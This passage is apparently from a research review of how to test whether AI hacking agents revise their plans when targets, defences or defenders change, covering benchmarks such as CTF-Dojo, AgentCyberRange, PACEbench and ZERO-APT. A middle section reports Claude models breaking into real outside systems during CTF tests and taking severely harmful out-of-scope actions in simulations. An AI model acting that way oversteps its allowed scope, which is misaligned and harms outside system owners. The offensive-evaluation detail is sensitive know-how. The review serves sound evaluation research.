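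Repeating a failed action can also help. When Janisch and colleagues moved their agent from the simulator to virtual machines, connections and exploits sometimes failed for no obvious reason, and the agent recovered by trying again. It had no memory, and a failed action left its view of the network unchanged, so it usually chose the same action again without having worked out that the fault was temporary.

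The ranking in the table also reflects differences in what each agent had to work with:

- MAML and Reptile practised on the test network.
- DDQN received the full list of possible actions at the start.
- The conceptual agent had handwritten rules for describing machines and for discarding pointless actions.
- DDQN and the conceptual agent trained on modified rewards.
- ReAct and LLM-BERT used a large pretrained model and needed much more computation per step.

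Ondřej and colleagues acknowledge this and present the study as a comparison of complete designs. They held out only one set of addresses, on one network with no defender. The results are good evidence that new addresses can make some trained policies fail, but much weaker evidence about which design handles them best.

### Why varied settings raised CTF-Dojo's count

Like Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek-V3 solved more of the CTF-Dojo challenges when their settings changed with each attempt. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* reports that DeepSeek-V3 solved 217 challenges with varied settings and 156 with fixed ones, a larger gain than Qwen3-Coder's. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of four attempts.

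Besides reducing overfitting, variety leads agents to explore more, according to the paper. An agent that makes the same wrong start four times has wasted three attempts, and a different file path might send it in another direction. Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, offer some indirect support from mathematics problems. They found that varying the wording, the language and the order of the worked examples can lead models to different solution paths and answers.

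Faulty challenges could produce the same result. A language model wrote the set-up files for CTF-Dojo, and an automated check found that 98% of the challenges started properly and responded on the network. But a challenge can respond and still be impossible to solve, for example because a file is missing. If a challenge with fixed settings has such a fault, all four attempts fail, while a fresh configuration may not have the fault. The paper mentions this as a benefit of varying the settings, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of more diverse attempts.

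The same arithmetic applies to both explanations. Let q be the probability that an agent solves a challenge in one attempt in a given configuration. If the configuration stays the same, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ over the possible configurations. If it changes with every attempt, the probability is 1 − (1 − q̄)ᵏ, where q̄ is the average value of q. For more than one attempt, the second probability is at least as high as the first.

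Suppose a fifth of configurations are faulty and the agent solves a working configuration half the time. Over four attempts, it solves 0.8 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 75% of challenges with fixed settings and 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% with varied ones. The rate is higher with varied settings because each faulty configuration spoils only one attempt instead of all four, not because the agent is more capable.

With one attempt, both formulas give 40%. In CTF-Dojo, however, the varied settings were already ahead after one attempt, and the gap then widened. More diverse attempts may explain why the gap widened, but they can't explain the initial lead, because a single attempt has no others to differ from. The varied challenges may have been easier on average, because more of them worked, or the lead may have been partly chance.

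An evaluator could find out by checking every configuration with a reference solution, as Evolve-CTF does, and adding a third condition in which all four attempts share one altered configuration. The success rate per attempt would show whether the alterations themselves help or hurt. It is also a better measure of brittleness than counting a challenge as solved after one success in four, which can make an agent look better with varied settings even when it succeeds on fewer attempts.

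### Testing an agent that looks before it acts

A change of location contradicts a plan only if the plan specifies a location. An agent that scans a network and attacks whatever it finds doesn't assume particular addresses, so new ones don't contradict its plan. ReAct probably played NetSecGame this way. Its wins show that it can carry out an attack at unfamiliar addresses, but they aren't evidence that it can revise a plan.

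NetSecGame also accepts only addresses that the agent has discovered, so it prevents a mistake that an evaluator would want to see: attacking an address remembered from elsewhere. On a real network, an agent can send a request to the address or port in a write-up. An agent that wins the game might therefore still rely on remembered locations when it can choose its commands freely.

Changing ports and file paths would probably provoke this mistake more often than changing addresses. An agent can seldom guess a machine's address, but many programs have a usual port and keep their settings in a usual place, so the agent may try those without checking. Neither NetSecGame nor CTF-Dojo tests the effect of changing only ports and paths. NetSecGame changed only addresses, and CTF-Dojo changed ports and paths together with everything else and counted only the challenges solved.

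A simple test would be to move a service off its usual port, leave the new port out of the task description, and check the log for requests to the old one. An agent that tries the old port first can then keep trying it or replan, as in the earlier example of the login page. An agent that scans first never had a mistaken plan to revise, so its run should count as neither a success nor a failure at replanning. Even an agent that recovers well has changed only one parameter and can carry out the rest of the attack as the write-up describes it.

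## Closing the expected route: other versions, sound hosts and missing hints

To test whether an agent can find a second attack, an evaluator has to make the first one fail permanently. Renaming or moving parts of the target isn't enough, because the attack still works. The cause of the failure should be one that occurs on real systems, because ordinary causes leave evidence the agent can use. An updated program, for example, usually differs from the old one in other visible ways. If the evaluator instead blocks the textbook step with a special rule, the agent may have no way to work out what happened, and the evaluator learns little from its failure.

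### Four ways to close a route

A host is a machine on a network, and a service is a program on it that accepts connections. Either is sound if it has no known weakness that an attacker could exploit.

| Target | Why the expected step fails | What counts as adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Another version | The developers have fixed the flaw, or this release never had it | Checks whether the flaw is there, drops the attack and looks for a weakness that this version does have |
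| Non-default setting | The flaw is in the code, but something the attack needs is missing or switched off | Works out what is missing, then gets round the gap or leaves the service alone |
| Several services, few of them weak | The service that the agent tries first is sound | Limits its effort on each service and moves on when the evidence points elsewhere |
| Sound host | The machine has no known weakness | Covers the plausible routes, then reports that it found no way in and lists what it checked |

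Linux distributions often fix a flaw in an older release without moving to a newer one, so a version scan may suggest a flaw that is no longer there. The agent's first attempt is then reasonable, and the test is what it does after that attempt fails. It helps to run the same agent on a copy of the target that still has the flaw. If the agent can't exploit the flaw there, it has no working textbook attack to give up, so its failure on the fixed version isn't a failure to replan.

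A setting can also block one part of an attack but leave the weakness open. *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on targets with only the minimum software installed. On one target, a common payload (the code that runs after an exploit succeeds) failed because it relied on programs the machine didn't have, while another kind of payload could succeed. The agents couldn't know this in advance, so trying several payloads was sensible. But they also changed other parameters and often ran out of time or steps. A useful sign of adaptation in this case is that each new attempt tests a different guess about what the machine lacks.

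### One weak service among several

Luo and colleagues mainly tested the third design. They took 30 publicly known flaws that let an attacker run code on the machine, and built ten servers around each. Five of the ten ran one sound service alongside the vulnerable one, and the other five ran three sound services. They drew the sound services from a pool of 14 common programs and never repeated a combination, which gave 300 different servers.

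The agents received their own address, the target's address and an instruction to gain remote control of the target. They had two scanning tools and Metasploit, a library of ready-made exploits, but no web search and no information about the services. Each run ended after 40 steps or 40 minutes. A model had three tries at each server and needed to succeed only once.

The 19 models date from June 2024 to December 2025, so all are now old. Their success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 69.3% on servers with one sound service and 68.7% on those with three. The averages across all the models were 38.9% and 36.2%, so adding two sound services made little difference.

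This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. With at most four services and 40 steps, an agent can make a few wrong choices and still succeed. Every server also had a weak service, so continuing to attack was always the right choice.

Luo and colleagues attributed 46% of failures to the limits of the tools and 42% to agents using the tools badly. In the rest, agents mostly spent too long on sound services or kept scanning after they had what they needed. The 46% includes cases where Metasploit had no exploit for the flaw. Agents that depended on Metasploit could not exploit the flaw in those cases, so the figure partly reflects what the researchers supplied.

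Some of the bad tool use looks like a failure to replan. Several exploits may exist for the same program, and agents that had picked the wrong one often kept adjusting its parameters instead of trying another. Another agent scanned only the low-numbered ports and attacked a sound login service it found there, while the weak service was on a higher port. When a scan like this found nothing at all, agents often widened it. Finding a service looks like progress even if it is the wrong one, whereas an empty result plainly contradicts the plan. To make a test harder, an evaluator can therefore put a sound service where the agent expects the weak one, instead of leaving nothing there.

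Qwen3-235B made both good and bad adjustments in one successful run. It first tried to log in to a secure service with a default username and password. When this failed, it changed the payload twice, which could hardly have helped because a payload runs only after the login works. It then moved to a vulnerable database service and tried one exploit with two payloads before switching to another. The second exploit failed at first because a port it needed on the agent's own machine was already in use, but it worked once the agent chose a different port. Each change of service, exploit or port was a response to something the agent had learned.

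Gemini 3 Pro Preview also exploited a flaw that became public in April 2025. Its training data ended that January, so it can't have been following a remembered write-up of the flaw. It identified the program from its scans and searched Metasploit for a match. Because Metasploit supplied the attack, the run shows that the model could choose a method to fit the target but doesn't show whether it could devise one.

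### What hints can diagnose

Luo and colleagues sorted failures by studying the records of the runs. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead gave the agent some of the missing information to see whether it would then succeed. They used an open set of tests released in June 2026.

The web part has 110 weaknesses in 15 real applications. Of these weaknesses, 56 were already public, 18 were previously undisclosed, and the researchers added 36. The network part has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal hosts, of which 43 belong to the intended attack chains and 113 are decoys. Liu, Dai and colleagues call this part post-exploitation, meaning the stage after an attacker has gained a foothold, although the agents still had to break into the first machine.

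Six systems had up to 150 steps for each web application and 500 for each network, with a two-hour limit. At the lowest hint level, they received only the website's address or the network's entry points. The next level added the locations of the website's weaknesses or a map of the network. The highest level also gave the type of each web weakness or named specific weaknesses in the network. The table shows the average success rate over three runs, as a percentage.

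| System | Web, no hint | Web, location | Web, location and type | Network, no hint | Network, map | Network, map and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 16.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 14.5 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max with Qwen Code | 12.4 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 8.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
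| DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Code | 8.2 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| Kimi 2.6 with Kimi Code | 3.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

The web results suggest that finding the weakness was a large part of the problem. Telling GPT-5.5 the location doubled its success rate, and telling it the type as well added almost nothing. Without hints, its success rate fell from 35% for weaknesses two interactions from the front page to 11% for those six away. But even with both hints it failed on two thirds of the weaknesses, so it must often have had trouble carrying out the attack too.

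Dividing 16.1 by 32.1 suggests that GPT-5.5 found about half of the weaknesses, but this relies on the doubtful assumption that it could exploit those it found as easily as those it was told about. Another study allows a rough check.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, asked five open-source agents to name the vulnerability in each of 50 web targets. Whenever an agent got it wrong, they supplied the right answer and let it try the attack. They report that agents find about 50% of vulnerabilities but can exploit up to 90% once they know what to attack. However, the 90% comes from an agent that also had a collection of attack templates, and the large gap between finding and exploiting disappears when the conditions match. Without the templates, the five agents named 54% of the vulnerabilities on average and exploited 57%. With them, they named 87%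 and exploited 75%.

The more useful result is that in 51 cases without templates, an agent named the wrong vulnerability but succeeded once it was told the right one. If the count covers all five agents on the 50 targets, they exploited 91 of the 134 vulnerabilities they had found (68%) and 51 of the 116 they had to be told about (44%). Vulnerabilities that are easier to find are apparently also easier to exploit. The simple calculation would therefore put these agents' finding rate at 64%, when it was 54%.

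The same bias would make the estimate of one half too high for GPT-5.5, but two other effects push it the other way:

- **Budget.** Each web application had about seven weaknesses on average, and the agent had 150 steps for all of them. A location hint saves steps on searching, which leaves more for the attacks.
- **Scoring.** Only weaknesses on the researchers' list counted. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, and got no credit for it in the main score. Hints steer an agent towards the listed weaknesses, so its score can rise without any improvement in its ability to find flaws.

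The hint effect is therefore good evidence that searching held the agents back, but it doesn't measure by how much.

The network results are harder to interpret. A network map barely changed GPT-5.5's success rate, while the fullest hint raised it by nearly 14 points. But that hint could include the locations of leaked passwords as well as named weaknesses, so it supplied part of the attack route as well as the target. Liu, Dai and colleagues also report that GPT-5.5 failed to break into one service with Metasploit in one run but succeeded in another run with an exploit it wrote itself. This shows that it had a second method available, but not that it replanned after a failure, because the two attempts came from separate runs.

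All of these hints point an agent toward a route, and none reveals that a route is closed. To diagnose a failure to replan, an evaluator could restore the run to the point where the textbook step had just failed and continue it several times under each of three conditions. The agent would get no hint, learn only that the expected flaw is fixed, or learn where the other weakness is. If it succeeds far more often when told the flaw is fixed than with no hint, it was able to find another route but had stuck with the old one. If it succeeds only when told where the other weakness is, its problem was finding that route. If it fails under all three conditions, it probably couldn't carry out the alternative attack, and the evaluator has learned little about its willingness to change plans.

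### Hosts with nothing to find

Even a hint that gives only a location confirms that a weakness exists. An ordinary CTF also confirms this, because every challenge has a flag. In *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this a "presumption of guilt" and tried to remove it by mixing vulnerable hosts with fully updated ones. The agents didn't know how many weaknesses there were.

The best model Liu, Huang and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.41 on single weak hosts and 0.26 on networks of several hosts. They attribute the drop to the sound hosts in the networks, but the two sets contained different challenges. Their main example is a vulnerability that several models exploited on its own but none exploited in a network. However, they describe every host in that type of network as weak, so sound hosts can't explain the failure.

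AgentCyberRange has far more sound hosts, and its agents wasted many steps on them even though the instructions warned of decoys and advised against spending equal effort on every entry point. GPT-5.5 did better in one network, where it set aside several unpromising services before finding the way in. But the score counts only the hosts an agent has broken into, so it gives no direct credit for recognising a sound one. The instructions also told agents to use as much of their budget as possible, which gives them little reason to stop and report that there is nothing to find.

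A test of this ability needs a verdict on each host, and it must include weak hosts as well as sound ones, or an agent that always gives up would get a perfect score. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) shows that agents can fail to exploit a target for reasons unrelated to it. It ran four models 100 times each against a machine with three weak services, and 60 of the 400 runs exploited none of them. About half of those 60 were Claude runs, most of which got stuck on API errors. Another eight were Gemini runs that quit during the initial scan.

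The share of sound hosts also affects how reliable a report of "no way in" is. Suppose an agent gives that report for 90% of sound hosts and 15% of weak ones. The report is correct 86% of the time if half of the hosts are sound, but only 40% of the time if a tenth are. Evaluators should therefore publish both error rates. They should also accept the report only when the agent has examined the services that were actually running, and discard runs that ended in technical errors.

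An agent that finds no way into a sound target may look for one outside the exercise. Anthropic has analysed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during CTF tests. The instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope and stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

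Anthropic then simulated another incident, making the only solution one that lay outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The two newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do on a real network. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution in scope.

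An evaluator should count these runs as failures, even though they would score well on a crude measure of adapting, such as the number of different routes an agent tries. The 80% also shows that stating the scope isn't enough, so the network has to be isolated as well. The agent also needs a way to end the run by reporting that it found nothing, and instructions that make clear this can be the right answer.

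### When an earlier attack leaves the door open

Evaluators can also change a target unintentionally by using it twice. RAND, an American research organisation, found this in a follow-up to a study of human attackers. The original study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), gave CTFs to novices and to people with technical experience. Participants had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, but they almost never solved the harder CTFs.

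Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then tried the same challenges with Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The title mentions novices because the prompts contained no real security knowledge. But the researchers ran the agent themselves and stepped in when a process hung, so the study measures what the agent can do with simple prompts more directly than what novices would achieve with it.

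During these tests, one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target, which Sperisen and colleagues call a piggy-back attack. The earlier model had met some of the preconditions for later steps, so the second model could skip that work. No write-up would have described the target in this state. Using that progress was a form of adaptation, but here the unexpected observation made the task easier instead of blocking the plan.

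Runs on a reused target aren't independent, because changes left by one run can affect the next. If one run completes three steps out of four and the next completes the last, a rule that counts any success in three tries will count an attack that the agent never completed in a single run. If two models share a target, the comparison between them will depend on which ran first. Changes left by a failed attack can also make the target harder, and an evaluator might then mistake the effect of that damage for brittleness in the agent.

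The remedy is to rebuild the target before every run. Yu and colleagues did this to remove any access left by earlier attacks. Luo and colleagues also replaced the agent's own machine, where saved passwords, notes and open connections can remain between runs. Comparing each rebuilt target with a clean copy would catch resets that only partly worked.

The effect of leftovers from earlier attacks is also worth testing. Sperisen and colleagues point out that owners may only partly repair a system after an attack, which would let an agent break in faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest. An evaluator could build two copies of a challenge, one clean and one with an account created by an earlier intruder, and compare the steps an agent needs on each. In an authorised test, the agent should also tell the owner about the account, because it is evidence that someone else has broken in.

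## Adding defences and defenders that respond

A patched flaw or a missing program stays that way for the whole run, so an agent that discovers it can rely on what it found. The same is true of a static control, such as a traffic filter. But a defender who responds during the attack can make the agent's findings out of date by resetting a password, closing a port or disconnecting a machine.

Each failure against a static control helps the agent narrow down its options, but when a defender is responding, the agent also has to question facts it had already confirmed. Suppose a defender has a 5% chance of resetting a stolen password at each step the agent takes. The probability that the password still works is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, after ten steps, and about 21% after 30. If a login fails because the password was reset, an agent that treats the password as certain will misread the failure, perhaps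 as a mistake in its own command. Trying again also becomes riskier, because each attempt may alert the defender.

A defender that responds tests an agent's replanning more severely than fixed defences do, but the results are harder to interpret because the evaluator no longer controls exactly what the agent will face.

### The same task with a control switched on

The simplest way to add a defence is to take a task that agents can already do and add a security control to it. For *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues placed simple web applications with known vulnerabilities behind three widely used firewalls that inspect web traffic. The firewalls were up to date, and the agent had no other way to reach the applications. Seven models from 2025 each had five attempts at each of the three challenges, with up to 150 steps per attempt, and none succeeded.

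The paper presents this as a sign that models had not yet crossed a safety red line, but it gives no results for the same applications without the firewalls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven models, solved 7 of the 17 ordinary single-host challenges. At that rate, it would fail all three challenges about 20% of the time even without the firewalls. The real figure for this model is probably lower, because the applications behind the firewalls were deliberately simple. DeepSeek-V3 solved only one of the 17, so its failure on all three defended challenges is almost no evidence about the firewalls' effect. The paper also has no reference solution for the defended challenges. It states that success would require a new way past the firewall or an undiscovered flaw in it, but doesn't show that either existed.

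A later run of the same challenges suggests that at least one of them is solvable. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested ten newer models with a different agent framework. Their results table gives GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.1 a score of 0.333 on the defended challenges, or one solved out of three, but they write that no model succeeded. The table is more likely to be right, because the three models' overall scores only add up if the 0.333 is included, and the text seems to reuse wording from the 2025 paper (the 2026 paper's conclusion still mentions seven models). But the three models may all have solved the same challenge, in which case nobody has shown that the other two are solvable.

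*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether agents can keep their access to a system after breaking in. Unlike PACEbench, it ran each of its 128 tasks with the systems' built-in security controls both on and off. With three attempts per task, turning the controls on lowered agents' success rates by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3% (7 to 17 tasks). These controls count as static because they enforce fixed rules, although the paper calls them active defences.

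Its observation about how agents failed may be more useful than the rates. When a policy blocked an action, agents often treated the refusal as an ordinary error. They noticed that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it, so they kept correcting commands that the policy would block anyway, when they needed a different approach. Telling the agent that a policy blocked the action, like giving it the hint that a flaw is fixed, would show how much of the difficulty was in the diagnosis.

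### Attack-and-defence contests

In an attack-and-defence contest, two teams receive identical vulnerable machines. Each team tries to break into the other's machine while repairing its own and keeping its services running. Because teams make repairs during the match, a weakness present at the start may be gone a few minutes later.

CAIBench, a set of tests by Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, includes 20-minute contests on ten machines. Each team has one attacking and one defending agent, which share what they learn. A team earns 100 points for a flag from an ordinary user's account and 200 for one that requires full control of the machine. Every minute, an automatic check awards the team 13 points if its service is working and deducts points for failures. GPT-5 won on 40% of its machines, Claude Sonnet 4 on 20%, and alias1, a model made by the researchers' own company, on 25% across its matches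 with the other two.

These win rates appear to be the 20–40% success rate mentioned earlier, and they are a poor measure of ability. Each contest has at most one winner, so with nine ties in 20 contests the average win rate had to be 27.5%, however good the teams were. Two flawless teams would presumably tie every time, giving both a win rate of zero.

A team can win without a successful attack, because keeping a service up for the full 20 minutes is worth about 260 points, nearly as much as capturing both flags. According to the match timelines, attacks rarely succeeded and services often broke or went down. The attackers were never tested on the same machines without an opposing team, so we can't tell whether the defenders stopped the attacks or the attacks would have failed anyway.

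Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, counted attacks and repairs separately. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on a commercial training platform, with Claude Sonnet 4 in every role. Of the 46 teams, 28.3% gained some access to the opponent's machine and 54.3% repaired at least one weakness in their own. Only 23.9% made a repair and kept their service fully available, and 15.2% also kept the opponent out for the whole match.

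Balassone and colleagues conclude that the defenders' advantage disappears once defence has to meet realistic conditions. That is a fair point about defence, but they did not also tighten the standard for attacks. They still counted any access as a successful attack, although only one team in 46 took full control of a machine. As in CAIBench, they did no runs without a defender.

In a contest, each team's machine starts as an exact copy of its opponent's, which suits the study of replanning very well. Whatever a team learns on its own machine works like a fresh write-up of the target. The defending agent may find a weakness there and pass it to the attacking agent, which tries it on the opponent's machine after the opponent has fixed it. An evaluator would want to examine these attempts, but a win rate or an access rate combines them with everything else.

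### An automated defender with a judge

An opponent that is also competing for points will defend well in some matches and badly in others. *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) instead uses a defender with three settings and a judge that makes the final decision. The attacker starts with access to a Windows server and a goal such as stealing passwords or copying out data. In each round, the attacker acts, the defender reads the system's logs and reports any intrusion it sees, and the judge scores the defender's evidence from 0 to 100. If the score reaches 75, the attack results from that round don't count and the judge bars the actions that the defender caught.

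The weak defender has no detection rules and reads logs cluttered with normal activity. The medium one has clean logs and four rules, and the strong one also has information about the attacker's known methods. Zheng and Zhu compared four attacking systems, all using Claude Opus 4.7, in five scenarios with 20 runs each, so every percentage below comes from 100 runs.

| Attacking system | How it plans | Weak defender | Medium defender | Strong defender |
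|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO-APT | Revises its plan after each ruling | 94% | 77% | 52% |
| Claude Code | Decides as it goes | 94% | 63% | 37% |
| PentestGPT | Proposes commands for a person to run | 70% | 41% | 12% |
| Aurora | Writes the whole attack in advance | 84% | 20% | 0% |

Aurora's results are the most informative, because it can't change its script and so behaves much like an agent reciting a memorised sequence. Against the weak defender, it succeeded in all 80 runs of the first four scenarios. In the fifth, the researchers had blocked the main route beforehand, and Aurora succeeded in only 4 of 20 runs, compared with 18 for ZERO-APT and 16 for Claude Code. That scenario is close to a pure test of a static obstacle, and the systems that could replan mostly got past it. Against the strong defender, ZERO-APT's successes in the same scenario fell to 6 and Claude Code's to 5, while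 Aurora failed in every scenario.

The study is good evidence that a fixed script does badly when a defender is watching. It is weaker evidence about which of the other systems replans best, because those systems received different information. ZERO-APT's attacker got the judge's reasons for each ruling, while Claude Code learned only whether it had succeeded. Real attackers aren't told how they were caught, so this feedback may explain part of ZERO-APT's 15-point lead over Claude Code against the strong defender. Zheng and Zhu also tested a version of ZERO-APT without the judge's feedback and with its planning stages merged into one. With each scenario set to its default defender, success fell from 79% to 42%, but they acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two changes.

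The experiment has no arm without a defender. The weak defender comes close to one, since its rate of correct detections against ZERO-APT was only 3.3%, compared with 49.1% for the strong defender. Some of the decline from weak to strong results from the experiment's design, because Zheng and Zhu calibrated the 75-point threshold so that stronger defenders would reach it more often.

The defender in ZERO-APT only detects attacks. It doesn't reset passwords or disconnect machines, and what the attacker has learned about the system can remain useful even after the judge rules against the attacker. ZERO-APT therefore tests whether an agent can choose another method after the judge bars its first one, but hardly tests whether the agent notices when something it learned is no longer true.

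### Defenders that act, and penalties for alerts

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) let AI defenders act on networks of up to about 30 machines. Attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time on the undefended networks and 0–55% with defenders present. In one 15-machine scenario, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 left the attacker controlling nothing after 48 minutes. In another, it reduced the number of machines lost by 45% and tripled the time the attacker needed.

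Every successful move between machines in these tests relied on login credentials, knowledge that a defender can make false by changing a password. But the fall in success doesn't show how well the attackers coped with such changes. In the scenario with full containment, they may have failed to adapt, or the defender may have left them no workable alternative.

Penalizing alerts gives an agent a reason to avoid detection and takes fewer resources than adding a defender. The evaluator installs monitoring software and deducts points for each alert, or ends the run after a certain number. Suppose one route succeeds 80% of the time and sets off six alerts, while another succeeds 60% of the time and sets off one. The first is better if only success counts, but if success earns 100 points and each alert deducts five, the first averages 50 points and the second 55.

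Deducting points for each alert changes which route is best but doesn't change the target, so by itself it tests planning more than replanning. It gives the agent a reason to change its plan during the run only if the agent knows the rule and can tell that it has set off an alert. An agent that doesn't know about the penalty may get a low score for breaking a rule it was never told. Ending the run after an alert is more realistic in one respect, since an alert on a real network matters because of what the defender does next. Either way, evaluators should publish the success rate and the number of alerts separately, because a combined score depends on the penalty they chose for each alert.

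AISI's ranges had no such penalties, so it said it could not tell whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. AISI also expects undefended ranges to stop distinguishing between the most capable models. It plans to use ranges with active monitoring, detection software on individual machines and real-time response to incidents.

### Keeping the comparison fair

A defended run is evidence about replanning only when compared with an undefended run of the same task. Both runs need the same model, tools, instructions, starting access, budget and number of attempts, and should give the agent the same kind of feedback. When the defender works in real time, a slow model faces a harder test than a fast one because the defender has more chances to act between the model's steps. Having the agent and defender take turns, as in ZERO-APT, avoids this but also removes the time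 pressure that real attackers face.

When a defender reacts to what the agent does, two agents on the same range will meet different defences, and so will one agent on two runs. Repeating the runs averages out some of this variation, and evaluators can remove more by scripting the defender to follow a simple rule, such as resetting a password ten minutes after the agent first uses it. A scripted defender is less realistic than an AI one, but every agent that uses the password faces the same change, and evaluators can confirm in advance that another route stays open.

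That confirmation is essential because a defence can make a task impossible, even for a perfect replanner. Suppose success falls from 80% to 20% when a control is on. If every task is still solvable, the agent has lost three quarters of its successes. If only a quarter of the tasks are still solvable and they are no harder than before, the agent is solving 80% of those, the same rate as without the control, and shows no brittleness. For a static control, evaluators can tell these cases apart by running a reference solution with the control on.

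Testers should also check that the target still works. Liu, Yu and colleagues had one agent attack an application and another repair it over five rounds, and counted a defence as successful only if the attack failed and the service still worked. Their method reached 90% on this measure with no disruption to the service. With the cooperating agents they used for comparison, the attack failed in up to 60% of cases because the repair had broken the application. An attacker can't exploit an application that no longer runs, so testers can't use its failure to judge how well it changes plans.

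When a defender responds during the run, checking beforehand that the goal is reachable isn't enough, because the defender may close a route partway through. The evaluator can save a copy of the network after each defensive action and check whether the agent can still reach the goal from its current position. If it can't, the defender has contained the attack, and an agent that stops and reports that it has lost access has understood its situation correctly.

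## Reading transcripts to tell a revised plan from a repeated one

Once an evaluator knows that an altered target is still solvable, a drop in the agent's score shows that the change hurt its performance, but not how. The agents that exhausted their budgets in Evolve-CTF and those that repeated actions in NetSecGame may have been learning slowly or not at all. An evaluator can usually tell the difference from the transcript, which records each command and its result. The reader needs fixed rules for judging the transcript, because almost any failed attempt looks foolish to someone who knows the solution.

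### Coding a surprise point

The person who labels the transcript, called the coder, reads it in order and ideally doesn't know how the run ended. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before reading a result, write down what the agent expects from the action. If the agent hasn't said, infer it from the command. Logging in with a certain password, for example, implies a belief that the password works.
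2. Mark the surprise point, the first result that contradicts this expectation.
3. Code whether the agent noticed. It did if it mentions the contradiction, or if its next actions only make sense on the assumption that it registered the result.
4. Code whether the agent changed its plan because of what it saw.
5. Code whether it reached the next milestone within a limit set in advance, such as 20 actions.

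Milestones should describe results, such as control of a machine, and not methods. Koyalwar checked how agents had obtained flags on 54 web targets (*Watching Agents Work*, the write-up of a talk at the 2026 security conference BSides Las Vegas). Half of the successful runs had left the intended path, and 27% used a different exploit from the one the challenge was written around. A coder with a checklist of intended steps would have marked many of these runs as stalled.

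The link to an observation in step 4 also matters. In one of Koyalwar's runs, the agent worked out that a service belonged to the test equipment and that the real target was elsewhere, then reversed this conclusion as its budget ran out. The reversal changed the plan, but it counts as replanning only if the coder can find a result that prompted it.

The main count should exclude surprise points where a new plan could not have helped because a defender had closed every route or the connection to the model had failed. It should also exclude temporary faults that a simple retry fixed. In those cases the agent made progress without revising its plan, so the coder should record them separately.

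### An invented example

Suppose coders find 50 surprise points in an agent's runs on altered targets. These figures are invented.

| Stage | Surprise points | Share of previous stage | Share of all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result contradicted the plan | 50 | – | 100% |
| Agent noticed | 42 | 84% | 84% |
| Agent revised its plan | 30 | 71% | 60% |
| Agent reached the next milestone | 18 | 60% | 36% |

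The eight points lost at noticing are cases where the agent misread a result or took a failure for a success. A larger budget wouldn't help much, because the agent doesn't know anything is wrong. The 12 lost at revision are the clearest evidence of persistence, because the agent registered the problem and carried on with the old plan. In the last 12 cases the agent did replan, but its new plan was poor or it couldn't carry the plan out. Training the agent to give up sooner might fix some of the failures to revise, but it wouldn't help with these.

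Another agent could reach the same 36% by noticing 48 contradictions, revising its plan 46 times and making progress 18 times. That agent almost always revises its plan after noticing a contradiction, but fewer than half of its revisions lead to progress. Evaluators who publish only the overall figure would make the two agents look identical.

If the first agent revised its plan every time it noticed a problem, and 60% of revisions still led to progress, it would succeed at about 25 points instead of 18. This estimate is probably too high, because an agent is more likely to stay with its plan where the alternatives are hard to see.

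If the 50 points were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 36% would run from about 24% to 50%. The true uncertainty is larger because one run can contribute several points, and an agent that is confused at one will often be confused at the next. Evaluators should therefore calculate the interval by resampling whole runs.

### Repeats, retries and new routes

Two further measures describe what the agent does after a surprise. The first is the share of actions, between the surprise point and the next milestone or the end of the run, that repeat a failed action without a relevant change. The second is the number of steps the agent takes to drop a failed route, counted from the surprise point to its last action on that route.

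The step count is easy to get wrong when a run ends with the agent still on the failed route. Suppose an agent leaves the route after four steps in half of its runs and stays on it until the cutoff in the other half. Averaging only the runs where it left gives four steps, which makes the agent look quicker to adapt than it is. Evaluators should also report how often the agent never left the route.

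Both measures depend on telling a retry from a new route. To do this, coders can assume that what the failed attempt revealed is true and ask whether the next action could still work. In the earlier four-step example, the settings file contains no password, and opening it with another tool can't change that, so doing so is a retry even if the command looks very different. Searching elsewhere on the server for a way into the database is a new route. Coders can use a third label, adjustment, for changing one parameter to test a particular guess about the target, which falls between the two.

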